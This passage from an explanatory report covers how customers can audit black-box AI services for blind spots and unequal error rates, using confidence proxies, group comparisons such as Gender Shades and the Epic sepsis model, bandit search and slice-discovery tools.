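The same formula also bounds the failure rate when n tests produce no failures. A true failure rate of p would give such a run with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 clean tests, the limit is about 1%.

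That limit applies to the traffic as a whole, not to each group within it. A group that makes up 2% of traffic would supply only about six of the 300 tests, and six tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in that group.

Suppose a blind spot covers 2% of traffic, and the model is wrong on 60% of the inputs in it. A random test hits one of these errors with probability 0.02 × 0.6, or 1.2%. In 250 tests, the chance of hitting at least one is 1 − 0.988²⁵⁰, or about 95%, but the expected number is only three. If the model also errs on 3% of everything else, the auditor can expect about ten errors in total, with no indication of which three come from the blind spot.

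Faulty labels make the pattern even harder to see. If labellers wrongly reject 1% of right answers, 250 tests will produce two or three false errors. A judge that rejected 15% of right answers, like the one in *Beyond Case Law*, would add about 36. Getting a second opinion on each reported error takes little work and removes most of the false ones, but it can't recover real errors that the first check missed.

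The auditor would need about 2,500 labels to collect 30 errors from this blind spot by random sampling, which would cost $25,000 with a specialist who charges $10 an answer. If the auditor already knew which inputs belonged to the blind spot, 50 labels would be enough, and they would cost $500.

### Replacing a missing confidence score

To search for confident errors, an auditor needs a measure of the model's confidence. The method of Lakkaraju and colleagues accepts a proxy, which is useful now that many APIs don't return logprobs. The auditor can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, repeat the question and count how often the answers agree, or compare the answer with another model's. The choice of proxy also determines which errors count as unknown unknowns, so the auditor should fix the cutoff before the search starts.

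Asking the model to state its confidence as a number is cheapest because it needs only one call. ConfidenceBench tested this on 15 models, using questions with four options each. It used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing at 25%. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%.

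Stated confidence can therefore be useful, but how useful depends heavily on the model, and newer models were not always better. Small models are particularly poor. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Models may still contain better information about their accuracy, but a customer with black-box access can't read it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found an internal signal that tracked accuracy well but was almost unrelated to the confidence the models stated.

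Another way to score confidence is to repeat the question and measure how often the model gives the same answer. If it does so in 9 of 10 runs, its agreement is 90%. This assumes that a model that is guessing will give different answers each time. Ding tested the method on 265,000 answers, 50 per question, collected by 53 people on a university course. Agreement predicted correctness only weakly, and it worked worst for the most consistent model. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those. In a smaller check on Claude models, answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 36% of the time for Opus 4.7 and 20% for the cheaper Sonnet 4.6.

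Checking whether a model's answers vary can miss errors that it repeats every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 random repeats all have the same meaning as the model's first, wrong answer. The paper tested a detector that measures how much the repeated answers vary in meaning, and scored it by how often it ranked a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one. The detector scored 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied between repeats but only 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones, where 0.5 is chance. The low scores follow almost by definition, since self-consistent errors have no variation to measure. More worryingly, in larger models of the Qwen and Llama families, varying errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

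Reasoning seems to make this worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Logprobs were not a safe alternative, because in some cases a high log probability predicted a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with it on. A customer whose API returns logprobs should therefore check on labelled inputs whether a high log probability predicts a right or a wrong answer.

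Querying a second model can expose some of the errors that asking the first model again misses. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measured how similar a model's answers were to one another, then subtracted their similarity to other models' answers. If those figures were 0.95 and 0.40, the gap would be 0.55, meaning that the model's answers were consistent but differed from the other models' answers. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, the wrong ones had clearly larger gaps than the correct ones. The method worked best on questions with a single right answer. It needed no more calls than repetition, since it used two answers from each of five models instead of ten from one.

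In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) give one model's answer to a second model and measure the probability the second assigns to each token, so neither model has to generate more answers. In their example, the first model wrongly answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the second assigns "1942" a low probability. On a broad multiple-choice test, this signal ranked wrong answers as more doubtful than right ones 73% of the time, against 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. The method requires logprobs only from the second model, which can be an open-weight model on the auditor's own computer. But all the models in the experiment were small, so the result may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

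How well this works depends on how often the two models share errors, and the evidence conflicts. Tan and colleagues found that when one Qwen model was consistently wrong, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. In Ding's study, gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, compared with about five expected by chance. The two results aren't directly comparable because Tan and colleagues counted every question the first model consistently got wrong, including those the second got right, while Ding counted only questions both got wrong. Ding's questions were also multiple choice, which makes a match more likely.

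The studies described earlier suggest that models make many of the same errors, and a majority vote doesn't correct errors that most of the models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Disagreement between models is therefore a good reason to check an answer, but an answer shouldn't be trusted just because the models agree on it.

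Repeating a query to see whether the answers vary can cost more than paying a person for the correct answer. If a query to a reasoning model costs 6 cents, as in the earlier example of 10,000 questions for $600, ten repeats cost 60 cents, or six times as much as a 10-cent human label. Stopping once the answers clearly agree cut the average number of repeats in Ding's data from 50 to about 20 without raising the error rate. Even so, repetition makes sense mainly when queries are cheap or only an expensive specialist can supply the answer. An auditor who buys labels only where answers vary or models disagree will also miss errors that the model makes consistently and other models share, so part of the budget has to go on inputs where every signal indicates that the model is right.

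## Comparing error rates across groups chosen in advance

An auditor who suspects that a model handles some group of inputs badly can test that group directly instead of waiting for random sampling to turn up its members. They collect labelled examples of the group and of a comparison group, send both to the service and compare the error rates. This works even if the API returns only a label. The best-known outside audits of commercial AI products used this method.

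### The calculation

Suppose a shop tests a service that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable. The service gets 20 of 100 Spanish reviews wrong and 8 of 100 English ones, a difference of 12 percentage points. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of reviews, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

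The square root is about 0.048, so the margin is about 9.5 points and the interval runs from 2.5 to 21.5 points. The service probably does worse on Spanish, but the gap could be anything from slight to severe. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, so with 400 reviews in each language and the same error rates, the interval would narrow to about 7 to 17 points.

The groups should be about the same size, even if they aren't in real traffic. If 5% of the shop's reviews were in Spanish, a random sample of 200 would contain only about ten of them, and the margin would grow to about 25 points. Balancing the groups means that the overall error rate in the test no longer matches the rate in use. The balanced test has an error rate of 14%, but the rate in traffic with 5% Spanish reviews would be 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 8%, or 8.6%.

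An auditor looking for unknown unknowns would count only errors the model made with confidence above τ. The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent, so 100 reviews by five customers provide less information than 100 reviews by 100 customers. If the Spanish reviews are also longer, length rather than language may explain the gap.

### Face analysis

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested whether commercial face analysis services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ correctly labelled faces as male or female. The tests took place in April and May 2017.

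Existing collections of photographs contained too few people from some groups. Only about 22 of the 500 people (4.4%) in a US government benchmark were women with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where a relatively large share of members were women. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers reduced to "lighter" and "darker". The table gives the error rates.

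| Service | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. The sample had about 271 darker women and 318 darker men, so by the formula above, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between Microsoft's error rates on the two groups is about 9 to 20 percentage points.

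Comparing error rates by sex or skin type alone would have understated the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker faces, about half its rate for darker women. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker faces but almost no darker men.

Picture quality was another possible explanation, because the European portraits tended to be sharper. The researchers therefore analysed the South African portraits separately, since these were consistent in quality and showed both lighter and darker people. Microsoft's service mislabelled 23.8% of the darker women in this set and no one else.

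The companies received the results privately in December 2017, about two months before publication, and all three released new versions within 190 days. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested them in August 2018 on the same portraits, which no company had been given. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++. IBM's had fallen by only about half, from 34.4 to 16.7.

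Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered. Amazon mislabelled 31.4% of darker women and Kairos 22.5%, but neither mislabelled any lighter men. This suggests that publicly naming a company prompts it to fix its product. However, nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too.

IBM's own test of its new version found an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the outside audit found 17.0%. IBM counted only answers with a confidence above 99%, so its figure is relevant to a customer who discards all other answers. A customer who uses every label should expect an error rate closer to 17.0%.

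Better results on one task are also weak evidence of better results on others. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported on 189 face recognition algorithms. When the algorithms checked whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. IBM left the face recognition market in 2020 and shut down its endpoint, so nobody can repeat the original audit in full.

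### Speech recognition

Recordings of speech differ in more ways than official portraits do, so a fair comparison takes more care. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They chose 2,141 short clips from each group, keeping the speakers' ages and sexes and the clip lengths similar.

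They measured the word error rate, which is

(S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the service replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added and N the number the person spoke. If someone says 20 words and the service replaces three, omits two and adds one, the rate is 6/20, or 0.30.

Averaged over the five services, the error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft had the lowest rates, at 0.27 and 0.15, and Apple had the highest, at 0.45 and 0.23. A transcript with more than half its words wrong is of little use, and 23% of Black speakers' clips produced such transcripts, compared with 1.6% of white speakers' clips.

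To find out why, Koenecke and colleagues picked 206 pairs of short phrases. In each pair, a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same sex and similar age had said identical words. Error rates on most of the services were still about twice as high for Black speakers. Vocabulary and grammar could not explain that, so the services probably had trouble with pronunciation and rhythm. They thought the likely cause was too few recordings of Black speakers in the training data.

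Race was only a rough description of this blind spot. In Princeville, North Carolina, the median error rate for Black speakers was 0.38, but in Rochester, New York, it was 0.20, close to the 0.18 for white speakers in Sacramento. Errors rose when a clip had more features of African American Vernacular English, and the Rochester speakers used the fewest. A customer would therefore do better to test by dialect than by race.

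All the white speakers in the study lived in California and all the Black speakers in the East, so region may account for some of the gap. The clips also came from only 115 people, and clips from one person tend to share an accent, so the true standard errors are probably larger than the published ones, which are 0.005 or less. The paper thanks the companies' speech teams for their help but reports no changes to the companies' products.

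The problem persisted. *Decoding disparities* (2024) tested two Amazon services and OpenAI's Whisper on conversations between nurses and patients at home, and all three transcribed white patients more accurately. For Amazon's general service, the median error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* (2026). Both rates are higher than those from 2020, but the recordings were different, so the increase doesn't show that Amazon's service got worse.

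### A hospital's own patients

A customer can also treat all of its own inputs as the group and compare the model's results on them with the provider's published results. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model runs inside the hospital's records system, not on a public API, but hospitals also have to ask whether the seller's figures apply to them.

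*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a random patient who didn't. The AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76–0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

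*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) cites earlier findings that the model detected 33% of sepsis cases at standard alert settings and that 12% of its alerts were correct. About 7% of the hospital stays in the 2021 study involved sepsis. In 1,000 such stays, the model would detect about 23 of 70 cases and raise about 170 false alarms.

Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is true, but a higher threshold would also miss more cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying hospital administrators could see its full formula, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

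Part of the dispute was about what counted as a correct answer. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. One of them said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of when sepsis begins but was not wrong.

Measured accuracy also depends on when the predictions are made. In 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review, Jenna Wiens and colleagues at the University of Michigan found that the model's accuracy was 87% when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they stopped at the first order for a blood culture. They suspected that the model was partly picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

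Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82–0.92, compared with 0.65–0.84 for the first version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. But to catch 60% of cases with the second version, one health system had to raise alerts at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13–26% of the patients flagged had sepsis.

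The result also depends on what the auditor counts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), the second version of the sepsis model had an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once, but 0.62 when each prediction counted separately.

### Choosing queries as the answers come in

Researchers in these audits chose their test inputs without regard to the model's answers. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) instead use each batch of answers to choose the next batch of queries. Their method, BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), estimates the difference between a model's AUCs for two groups. If a toxicity filter has an AUC of 0.90 on comments about white people and 0.76 on comments about Black people, the difference is 0.14.

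The method starts from a large pool of inputs whose correct labels and groups the auditor already knows, and proceeds as follows:

1. Query the service on a few inputs from each combination of group and label, and record its scores.
2. Train two small stand-in models on the auditor's own computer. Both must match every score recorded so far to within a small tolerance, but one makes the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between the two.
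3. If half the distance between these bounds is below the error the auditor can accept, stop and report the midpoint.
4. Otherwise, find the inputs on which the two stand-ins disagree most, query the service on them and return to step 2. Extra weight for under-represented groups and labels keeps the queries from drifting too far from the make-up of the pool.

The method doesn't query the model on inputs where the stand-ins agree, because those inputs can do little to narrow the range. This differs from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke as many failures as they can. A red team that found 50 failures in each group would know that the model can fail on both, but not which group it fails on more often.

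Hartmann and colleagues first tried this on a toxicity classifier they had deliberately biased by corrupting its training labels. On average over 20 runs, the estimate came within 0.02 of the true gap after 144 queries. Stratified sampling, which draws random inputs from each group in proportion to its size, needed 5,956 queries, about 41 times as many.

They then audited a hosted language model, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Given a short biography, the model scored each of 28 occupations. The researchers compared how well the "professor" score separated professors from everyone else among men and among women. The gap between the two groups was small, roughly 0.02–0.045. Their method needed 340 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, while stratified sampling needed 1,748, about five times as many. To estimate it to within 0.05, their method needed 148 queries and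 stratified sampling needed 212.

For a customer of a cloud service, the fivefold saving is a better guide than the 41-fold one, but it is still optimistic. The researchers counted queries until the estimate was close to the true gap, which they knew because they had already scored all 50,000 biographies in the pool. An auditor would have only the range between the two stand-ins. For GPT-4.1-mini, that range contained the true gap only 33–37% of the time, although it usually missed by only about 0.01. An error of 0.02 is also about as large as the smaller gaps they were trying to measure.

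The method saves queries but not labels, since it needs the correct answers in advance. It also takes 17–40 seconds of graphics processor time per query. At 6 cents a call, the price in the earlier reasoning model example, making 1,408 fewer queries would save about $84. For many customers, a larger balanced sample would be simpler and give a more trustworthy interval. Adaptive sampling makes more sense when a service limits calls or charges a lot for each one.

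### Gaps that nobody thought to name

This kind of comparison can only find a gap between groups that somebody has named, however the auditor chooses the queries. In the white dog example, an auditor might compare large dogs with small ones, or indoor photographs with outdoor ones. If white dogs were equally common in each group, the error rates could match even if the classifier called every white dog a cat.

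Testing more groups soon becomes expensive. Ten yes-or-no properties, such as whether a review is long or mentions a price, make 1,024 combinations. At 100 labels per combination and 10 cents per label, testing them all would cost $10,240. Some would show high error rates by chance, so the auditor would have to correct for the number of comparisons. Customers also often lack the information to form the groups. A shop can see a review's language but probably not the reviewer's age.

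Even a carefully planned comparison can leave out people it should cover. Wong and colleagues compared the second Epic model's results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those associated with the groups' different rates of sepsis. But on Epic's advice, they excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable at that point. At the University of Michigan, those patients made up 30% of sepsis cases.

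## Searching a pool of real inputs with few labels

An auditor with no particular group in mind can start with a pool of unlabelled inputs and have a few labelled one at a time, using each result to choose the next. This works better than random sampling only if the model's confident errors cluster in ways the auditor can see, as they did with the white dogs.

### Grouping similar inputs

Lakkaraju and colleagues published the first algorithm for this task. It starts by dividing the confident predictions of the critical class into partitions, which are groups with similar features and confidence scores. Then, before requesting each label, it chooses which partition to draw the input from.

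Each partition has a pattern, a list of one or more conditions such as "contains *battery* and does not contain *refund*". For text, the features are the words present. For photographs, they are small patches of similar pixels. A standard data-mining program lists the combinations that occur often in the pool, and these become the candidate patterns. Every candidate q has a cost,

g(q) = λ₁g₁ − λ₂g₂ + λ₃g₃ − λ₄g₄ + λ₅g₅,

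where the weights λ set the importance of five terms:

- g₁ is the total distance, in features, between the inputs that fit the pattern and their own average.
- g₂ is the total distance, in features, between those inputs and the averages of the other patterns.
- g₃ is the same as g₁, but for confidence scores.
- g₄ is the same as g₂, but for confidence scores.
- g₅ is the number of conditions in the pattern.

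The method therefore favors patterns whose inputs resemble one another, differ from the rest of the pool and fit a short description. The model's confidence matters because two inputs with similar features and confidence scores have probably triggered the same rule inside the model.

The algorithm next looks for the set of patterns that covers every input at the lowest total cost. This is a weighted set cover problem, and no known method solves large cases exactly in a reasonable time, so the algorithm uses a greedy shortcut, repeatedly taking the pattern that covers the most new inputs per unit of cost. Suppose pattern A fits reviews 1–6 at a cost of 3, B fits reviews 5–8 at a cost of 1, and C fits reviews 7–10 at a cost of 2. The algorithm takes B first because it covers four reviews per unit of cost, while A and C each cover two. It still needs A for reviews 1–4 and C for reviews 9 and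 10, so the total cost is 6, although A and C alone would have covered all ten reviews at a cost of 5. If all the costs are positive, the greedy total is at most about ln N times the lowest possible total, where N is the number of inputs. The algorithm assigns an input that fits several of the chosen patterns to the one with the closest average.

These partitions reduced entropy by 32–37%, as described earlier. Errors spread evenly across eight partitions would have an entropy of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Cutting that by 35% gives 1.95 bits, about the entropy of errors spread evenly across four partitions. The method also concentrated errors more than k-means, a common clustering technique, whether k-means used the features, the confidence scores or both.

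### Choosing the next partition

Grouping inputs does not by itself show which partitions contain the errors. Each label used on a partition that has already produced errors leaves one fewer for partitions that might contain more. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts.

The algorithm of Lakkaraju and colleagues labels one random input from each partition. After that, it always draws from the partition with the highest score,

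ūᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where ūᵢ is the average reward from partition i so far, nᵢ is a weighted count of its labels, and n is the sum of those counts over all partitions. The square root is a bonus for partitions the auditor knows little about. The reward is the score described earlier, which subtracts γ times the cost of the label. In the experiments γ was 0.2 and every photograph cost 1, so an error earned 0.8 and a correct prediction earned −0.2. Text cost more to label the longer it was.

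The weights are needed because labelling uses a partition up. Suppose a partition of five inputs contains three errors. Once the auditor has found two of them, only one of the remaining three inputs is an error, so the early successes overstate what is left. In a partition of 1,000 inputs, two labels would change almost nothing. Each past label therefore has the weight

(inputs left in the partition now) / (inputs left just after that label).

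Discounted UCB, the standard method for rewards that change over time, reduces the weight of old results by a fixed fraction at every step, even in partitions it has not sampled since. The user also has to choose that fraction.

In a hypothetical example, the algorithm searches three partitions: A with 5 photographs, B with 10 and C with 10. The auditor labels one photograph from each and finds errors in A and C. The table shows the scores as the search continues.

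| Labels so far | Latest result | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Errors in A and C, none in B | 2.28 | 1.28 | 2.28 | A (tie with C) |
| 4 | Error in A | 2.03 | 1.43 | 2.43 | C |
| 5 | No error in C | 2.12 | 1.55 | 1.55 | A |
| 6 | No error in A | 1.56 | 1.60 | 1.58 | B |

After six labels, A has two photographs left, so its three labels have weights of 2/4, 2/3 and 2/2. These weights lower its average reward from 0.47 to 0.34. B gets the seventh label even though it has produced no errors, because one correct prediction is weak evidence about its other nine photographs.

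Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four collections, each with a different source of blind spots.

| Collection | Source of the blind spots | Critical class |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sentences from film reviews | Groups of negative sentences missing from the training half | Positive |
| 10,000 subjective or objective sentences | Groups of sentences missing from the training half | Objective |
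| 50,000 Amazon reviews | Training on electronics, testing on books | Positive |
| 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs | Only black dogs and non-black cats in the training half | Cat |

They let the search label 20% of the inputs above the 0.65 threshold. They measured regret, the difference between the total reward and that of an ideal policy that always draws from the partition with the highest expected reward. Over 100 runs, their bandit had the lowest regret on three of the collections. On the Amazon reviews, discounted UCB did slightly better with one fraction, but an auditor would not know in advance which fraction to use.

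The complete method also beat random sampling and labelling the least confident predictions first. It beat two rules that labelled the inputs least like the training data, although those rules needed access to that data and the bandit did not. Among the photographs, the bandit initially chose many white chihuahuas, until it had labelled them all. It labelled few of the white cats, which the model had seen in training.

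However, a 20% budget is generous. For a pool of 5,000 confident predictions, it means 1,000 labels, which cost $100 at 10 cents each but $10,000 from the specialist in the earlier example.

### Avoiding the same error twice

The bandit gets the same reward for its tenth white chihuahua as for its first brown dog. Bansal and Weld argued that this leaves the auditor with a poor understanding of the model. Near-duplicate errors score as highly as errors from several blind spots, and five errors from one corner of a blind spot score as highly as five spread across all of it. An error on a very unusual input also counts as much as one in a region where many of the customer's inputs lie. A bandit of this kind found the near-identical tabbies mentioned earlier, while Bansal and Weld's method found a more varied set in the same photographs.

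They proposed a utility that measures how much of the pool the discovered errors help to explain. If S is the set of errors found so far, its value is

U = Σₓ c(x) · max sim(x, s),

where the sum runs over every input x in the pool, c(x) is the model's confidence on x, and the maximum is over the errors s in S. Each input therefore counts according to its similarity to the nearest known error. The similarity is e^(−d/σ), where d is the distance between two inputs and σ controls how far an error's influence reaches.

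Suppose the pool consists of two clusters of ten inputs each. The model's confidence is 0.9 on every input, and the similarity is 0.8 between different inputs in the same cluster and 0 between clusters. The first error found explains itself fully and its nine neighbours at 0.8 each, so it adds 0.9 × (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 7.38 to the utility. A second error in the same cluster raises only its own similarity to a found error, from 0.8 to 1, so it adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. An error in the other cluster adds another 7.38. If the pool also had an input with no neighbours, an error on it would add only 0.9. Under the earlier utility, all of these errors would be worth the same.

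This utility is submodular, which means that an input never adds more to a longer list than to a shorter list contained in it. This is because a new error s improves the coverage of an input x only by the amount that sim(x, s) exceeds the best similarity so far, which never falls as the list grows. Finding the best possible list is intractable, but submodularity guarantees that a greedy search comes reasonably close. An auditor who knew where all the errors were and always took the one that adds the most utility would achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible value.

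Real auditors don't know where the errors are, so the practical algorithm multiplies what an input would add if it were an error by the estimated probability that it is one. The estimate starts from the model's confidence and changes as labels arrive:

φ = (λφ₀ + errors found in the cluster) / (λ + labels spent in the cluster),

where φ₀ is the starting estimate and λ is the number of labels it counts for. In the example, let φ₀ be 0.1 and λ be 2. After one error in the first cluster, φ there is (0.2 + 1)/3, or 0.4, and a second label is worth 0.4 × 0.18, or 0.07. A label in the other cluster is worth 0.1 × 7.38, or 0.74, so the algorithm goes there next.

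One disadvantage is that, in the same example, if the second cluster contained no errors, the algorithm would label all ten of its inputs before returning to the first. The auditor would then have only one known error in the first cluster, too few to describe a blind spot. Real clusters are less uniform, so the effect would usually be weaker. Even so, an auditor may want to use coverage to find the regions and then label more inputs in each one.

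Bansal and Weld rebuilt the four collections and compared their algorithm with the bandit and with the all-knowing greedy search.

| Collection | Gain over the bandit | Share of the all-knowing benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 24.1% | 63.1% |
| Film reviews | 42.7% | 58.8% |
| Amazon reviews | 41.9% | 73.5% |
| Cats and dogs | 46.4% | 48.3% |

The average share of the benchmark was 60.9%. The comparison is good evidence that the errors the bandit finds cover less of the pool, which matters to a customer who wants to know the full range of a model's failures. A customer who needs many examples of one failure may still prefer the bandit. The figures don't show that the new algorithm finds more errors, because Bansal and Weld scored both methods on their own utility function, which the bandit was not designed to maximise. The bandit even scored below the simple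 rule of labelling the least confident predictions first, and it was a reimplementation that used k-means clusters instead of the original patterns.

### Searching data that already has labels

Both methods depend on a measure of similarity. Bansal and Weld compared photographs by their raw pixels. By that measure, a white dog on grass may be closer to a white cat on grass than to a white dog on a sofa. A better option is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for an input so that similar inputs get similar lists. Several tools use embeddings to look for slices on which a model does badly, but they need a correct label for every input in the dataset. These tools suit customers who get those labels anyway, such as a bank that eventually learns which charges were fraudulent.

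An older tool, SliceFinder, doesn't use embeddings. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) groups it with methods for tables and other data with recorded properties. These methods search for conditions such as "nationality = Peruvian". They automate the comparisons in the previous section, but they cannot find a slice if nobody recorded its defining property. Tools for images and sound differ mainly in where their embeddings come from.

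| Tool | Basis for comparing inputs | Needs the model's internals? |
|---|---|---|
| SliceFinder | Recorded properties | No |
| Spotlight | The model's own representation | Yes, as designed |
| PlaneSpot | The model's own representation, reduced to two dimensions | Yes |
| Barlow | The representation of a separate, specially trained model | No |
| Domino | Embeddings from a model trained on inputs paired with text | No |

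Spotlight searches a model's own representation, the values the model computes just before its final answer, for dense regions with many errors. A cloud service doesn't return those values, so its customers need embeddings from another model.

Domino was built for that situation. For photographs, it uses CLIP, a public model trained on images and their captions, which gives a picture of a dog and the words "a dog" similar embeddings. Domino then fits a mixture model, which assumes that each input belongs to one of several hidden slices. Within a slice, the embeddings cluster around a centre, and each class has a fixed probability of being the correct label and a fixed probability of being the tested model's prediction. A slice might contain similar photographs whose correct label is usually "dog" and whose predicted label is usually "cat". A setting γ, unrelated to the γ in the bandit's reward,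 controls how much the labels and predictions count relative to the similarity of the images.

Finally, Domino suggests a name for each slice. It averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and looks for the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder. For a slice of white dogs, subtracting the average dog embedding should leave a vector close to the embedding of "white".

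Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino, which needs only black-box access to the model, in 1,235 settings with known slices, using natural images, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It identified the slice in 36% of settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On natural images, the first name it suggested was right for 35–41% of slices, depending on why the model failed.

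Using another model's embeddings sometimes improved the results. For trained classifiers of natural images, the share of the top ten images that belonged to the true slice was nearly 15 points higher with another model's embeddings than with the classifier's own. The gap was much smaller when the model had learned to rely on a misleading clue, such as the chest drain that often accompanies a collapsed lung. A model that relies on such a clue has to represent it, so its own embeddings help separate images with the clue from those without it.

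Plumb and colleagues found the opposite on artificial images. They drew simple shapes and trained 100 models to detect squares, but reversed the training labels for chosen types of picture, such as those with both a square and a circle. The models were almost always wrong on these types and 99% accurate on the rest, so the researchers knew every blind spot. They counted a blind spot as found if a tool's groups of images covered at least 80% of it, including only groups that lay at least 80% inside it. They repeated the test on photographs with both thresholds lowered to 50%.

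| Tool | Blind spots found, shapes | Reported groups that were false, shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Domino's discovery rate on the shapes rose from 64% to 80% when Plumb and colleagues gave it the model's own representation instead of CLIP's. CLIP learned from pictures on the web, which look more like ordinary photographs than striped rectangles. How well outside embeddings work for a customer therefore depends on how closely the customer's data resembles the data used to train them. They may work nearly as well as the model's own representation for a shop's product photographs, but a laboratory with microscope images may need a specialist embedding model. For the X-rays and brain recordings, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained embedding models of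 their own, using medical reports.

All four tools did much worse on photographs, even with the easier thresholds. They also found a smaller share of a model's blind spots when it had several, often because they merged two or more into one group. Among the shapes, 57% of the images in the blind spots that PlaneSpot missed were in merged groups.

The results may still be optimistic. Plumb and colleagues tuned each tool on 20 further models with known blind spots, which no auditor of a real service could do. On those models, Spotlight's discovery rate ranged from 48% to 88% depending on a single setting. Plumb and colleagues also invented PlaneSpot, and blind spots made by reversing labels may differ from natural ones.

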